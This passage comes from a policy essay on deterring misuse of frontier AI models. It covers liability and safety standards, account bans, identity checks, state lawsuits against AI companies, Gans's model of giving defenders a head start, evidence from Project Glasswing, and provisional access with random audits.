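| Both | $1.55m | $1.55m | $2.54m | $17.8m |

When the regulator uses both a standard and liability, its best standard falls from $2.56 million to $1.55 million. It no longer has to set the standard for the most dangerous firm, because the threat of lawsuits makes that firm spend more than the minimum anyway. If victims hardly ever sued, liability would add nothing and the best standard would go back to $2.56 million.

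Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone goes bankrupt or escapes a lawsuit. They study negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. But the firm has to choose its safeguards before it knows what the court will require.

For example, suppose a developer can spend $1 million, $2 million or $4 million on safeguards, which would leave expected harm of $3.8 million, $2.5 million or $1.8 million. Spending $2 million gives the lowest sum of spending and expected harm. If the developer knew that courts would require $2 million, it would spend that and owe nothing. But if it thinks courts are equally likely to require nothing or $4 million, spending $2 million leaves it liable half the time, for an expected cost of $3.25 million. Spending $1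 million has an expected cost of only $2.9 million, so it chooses that, even though the two possible requirements average $2 million.

A regulatory minimum helps because the developer no longer expects any court to accept less than the minimum. It therefore expects courts to be stricter and takes more care than the minimum requires. Kolstad and colleagues therefore recommend setting the minimum below the ideal level. They also find that when a firm is nearly sure of the legal standard, it spends slightly too much to stay on the safe side, and adding regulation makes this overspending worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later added a mild assumption that the argument needed.

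Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody knew what level of care the courts would expect. AI developers are in much the same position in 2026, which is a reason to require some checks before access even if developers are also liable afterwards. But the checks don't have to stop every bad user by themselves.

### Bans, removals and reports

The fastest response to misuse is to ban the account. Anthropic has banned enough accounts to study 832 of them in detail. A developer can ban an account within minutes of confirming misuse, but detecting the misuse may take much longer, and the attacker keeps anything already taken.

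The attacker can also open another account. If the developer takes ten days to detect each account and a new one takes a day to set up, the attacker has access for ten days out of every eleven, or 91 percent of the time. If an identity check raises the setup time to 30 days, the figure falls to 25 percent. An identity check before access can therefore make later bans more effective even if it doesn't recognise any attackers.

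Removal from an access programme is a heavier penalty, because a verified firm can't easily come back under another name. By default, Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to accept human review of automated safety flags. It can remove a firm for conduct that isn't an attack, such as using its access to serve customers without separate approval. A legitimate testing firm has a lot to lose from removal, but an intruder who joined to break into one company may not care about losing access afterwards.

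Developers can also report a user to the police, who can stop that person even if they no longer need the model. In April 2026, relatives of people killed or injured in a Canadian mass shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Miami Herald, they allege that OpenAI had known for eight months that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that it never alerted the police. If that is true, a report might have saved lives.

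Because people who plan violence are rare, a duty to report every suspicious user would mostly produce false alarms for the police. It would also discourage people from talking frankly to a chatbot. A duty to report only specific and credible plans would avoid many of the false alarms, but the developer's staff would have to read the flagged conversations and judge which ones met that standard.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws cover only severe incidents and depend on the developer noticing them. Even a report filed at the 72-hour deadline would come too late to stop an intruder like the one who moved through Hugging Face's systems in a weekend. The reports are more useful for warning the next victim, or other developers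 whose models have the same weakness.

### Criminal cases and the state lawsuits

Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, if the police can find them and the authorities where they live will arrest them. Criminal cases are slow. Florida prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the person accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that his office would investigate what part the chatbot had played. The main benefit of criminal cases is to deter others, as it is with prosecutions for breaking export controls, which generally take years.

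States have also begun to sue AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, as the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing its risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

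Florida wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other changes, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that when several states subpoenaed the company in June over user safety, it said it would respond "constructively" and already had protections in place.

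These cases usually begin with a family's complaint or a police search of somebody's messages, so the harm comes to light after a death or injury. A court can't reverse that, but it can order the company to change a product that millions of other people use. The threat of a lawsuit can prompt changes sooner. Bloomberg Government reports that some chatbot companies had already changed their policies to prepare for possible investigations. OpenAI had a further reason to take Florida's suit seriously, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose the case to investors, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

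The state cases rely on product liability and consumer protection law, and they mostly concern what a chatbot told its own user. A hospital that lost patient records to a hacker who used an AI model would have a harder case against the developer. It would have to show that the model made a difference, and the developer could reply that the hacker would have succeeded with an open-weight model. The EU's recent Product Liability Directive makes one step easier by treating software, including AI, as a product, but the victim still has to connect the product to the harm.

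### Gans's model of a head start

Liability can also fall on organisations that fail to defend themselves. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) asks how to combine this liability with early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing. He models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A head start lets the bank remove flaws before the attacker begins. The bank works harder during that time if it would have to pay for more of the harm from a break-in.

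Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, because the attacker reacts. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly has to search faster, before the flaws disappear. The bank's extra spending can then cost more than the harm it prevents.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) contains a simple formula for this reaction. With convenient values for the attacker's costs and rewards, the attacker's best effort is 4√*m* − *m*, where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws. As *m* rises from 1 to 4, 9 and 16, the attacker's effort goes from 3 to 4, back to 3 and then to zero. The attacker's chance of finding a flaw before the defender does falls from 75 percent to 50, 25 and zero. Better defence therefore always helps in this example, but at first it helps less than it would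 if the attacker didn't respond.

The following invented figures show how this affects the choice of liability in a case like Gans's. A break-in causes $20 million of harm.

| Head start | Harm the bank must pay for | Bank spends | Chance of a break-in | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | $2m | 20% | $6.0m |
| None | All | $4m | 14% | $6.8m |
| Short | Half | $2m | 17% | $5.4m |
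| Short | All | $4m | 9% | $5.8m |
| Long | Half | $2m | 12% | $4.4m |
| Long | All | $4m | 1% | $4.2m |

With no head start, full liability makes the bank spend another $2 million to prevent $1.2 million of expected harm. With a short head start, the extra spending prevents $1.6 million of harm, still less than it costs. With a long one, the bank does most of the extra work while the attacker can't respond, so the spending prevents $2.2 million of harm and full liability is better. Gans likewise finds that longer preparation never justifies weaker liability, and that a long enough head start makes full liability best.

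A head start also delays everyone else's access. Suppose a short head start costs other users 5 percent of the value they would get from general release, and a long one costs them 20 percent. The next table shows the net benefit of each policy, where withholding the model is worth zero.

| Value of general release | Release at once, half liability | Short head start, half liability | Long head start, full liability | Best policy |
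|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | −$1.00m | −$0.65m | −$0.20m | Withhold the model |
| $7m | $1.00m | $1.25m | $1.40m | Long head start |
| $10m | $4.00m | $4.10m | $3.80m | Short head start |
| $20m | $14.00m | $13.60m | $11.80m | Release at once |

The more valuable the model is to other users, the shorter the head start should be. A shorter head start makes full liability less worthwhile, so a more valuable model can also justify weaker liability, which is one of Gans's main results. He also finds that when models improve both sides' searches, staged access is best in more cases, but the head start doesn't necessarily have to be longer, presumably because the bank also finishes its search sooner.

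Withholding a model is worth zero only if nobody else releases a similar one. If a rival does, the bank still faces the attack, and the first developer's customers have gone without the model without making the bank any safer.

Gans also assumes that the bank starts with few flaws. That may be reasonable for a large bank, but many hospitals and small companies have more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when investment in security is low, more investment by both sides tends to help the attacker. The defender has to find every flaw, and an early search may still leave many for an intruder to find.

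### Evidence from Project Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether giving defenders a head start helps. Mosk compared 13 large US organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview (the Glasswing firms) with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get it. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the comparison group, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

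The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, but the firms disclosed more flaws. If attackers exploited 14 of 1,000 flaws before and 14 of 2,800 afterwards, for example, the share would fall from 1.4 to 0.5 percent. The result is good evidence that publishing the additional flaws didn't help attackers much. It is weaker evidence that the head start reduced attacks, although attackers might otherwise have found some of those flaws later.

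Mosk also found a benefit for companies outside the programme. Independent bug-bounty researchers moved away from the Glasswing firms' code. A researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

Mosk's data don't show whether customers installed the fixes, and his study doesn't test Gans's claims about liability. To hold a software company liable for neglect, a court needs to know how many known flaws the company left unfixed. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that nobody measures what fraction of known flaws a company repairs before it ships a product, and that courts, insurers and buyers can't act on that figure until somebody does.

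### One irreversible harm or many small ones

Enforcement after misuse works best when the harm happens gradually. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to steal $10 million from 1,000 people at a steady rate over 100 days. If the developer bans the account on the tenth day, it prevents 90 percent of the loss. But if another criminal uses the model to steal a hospital's patient records in two hours, also causing $10 million of harm, a ban on the tenth day prevents none of it.

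The penalty needed for deterrence differs just as much. If courts punish half of those who commit a $10,000 fraud, a $20,000 penalty makes the expected payment equal to the harm, and many offenders could pay that. If they punish one in ten of those who do $10 million of harm, the penalty would have to be $100 million. Small frauds also leave complaints and bank records that a developer can use to learn what to look for. A developer may learn from a single disaster how to prevent the next one, but that doesn't help the first victims.

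Money may not compensate the victims of the worst harms. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation can only be partial, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and it may be best to add prior regulation. A pathogen made with a model's help is the extreme case, since nobody can recall it and the people responsible could never pay for the harm.

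When a capability could be misused for web scraping or routine fraud, a developer can reasonably give access freely and rely on bans and lawsuits afterward. For the most dangerous biology, it needs to refuse access or verify people before granting it. Writing exploits falls between these cases because some attacks do limited damage while others shut down a hospital.

### Provisional access, audits and revocation

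For capabilities in the middle, a developer can grant provisional access, as Irregular suggests, and expand or withdraw it after reviewing each user's record. Anthropic already does something similar. Applicants for its higher security tiers who qualify for a lower one get that tier while the company reviews the rest of their application. That review covers the applicant's documents, but a developer could also use the waiting period to audit what the applicant does.

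Suppose 1,000 people apply for a tool that writes exploits, and ten of them are attackers. With full access, each attacker would do $1 million of damage, or $10 million altogether. With provisional access, which might allow tests only on systems whose ownership the developer has confirmed, each could do $10,000. After a month, auditors catch eight of the ten, and the other two go on to get full access. The damage falls to $2.1 million. If the month of limited access costs each of the 990 honest users $1,000, the total cost is about $3.1 million, still less than the $10 million of damage under full access.

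The trial's weak point is that attackers can wait until it ends before misusing their access. If five of the attackers behave perfectly during the month and the auditors catch four of the other five, six attackers get full access and the total cost rises to about $7 million. That is still less than $10 million, but the developer has to keep auditing after the trial. Random checks are better for this than checks on a known date, just as an export inspector learns more from a visit the owner isn't expecting.

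Liability would make such a system more effective. A regulator could require testing firms to carry insurance, so that a victim could collect more than a small firm owns. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends mandatory insurance and audit trails because they make companies bear more of the cost of rare disasters. But insurance improves behaviour only if the insurer can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium however careless it is, and has less to fear from a lawsuit than it would without insurance. The developer's audit records could give insurers that information, if customers agreed to share them.

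A share of legitimate use could serve as an alarm in this system. For example, a developer might pause new admissions to a tier whenever a random audit finds that more than 2 percent of its members have misused their access. Members who have passed their audits would continue, so the maintainer who uses the tool honestly would not lose her access because of other people's misuse. The developer would still need an independent auditor, because a developer that audits itself could avoid the pause by looking less carefully.
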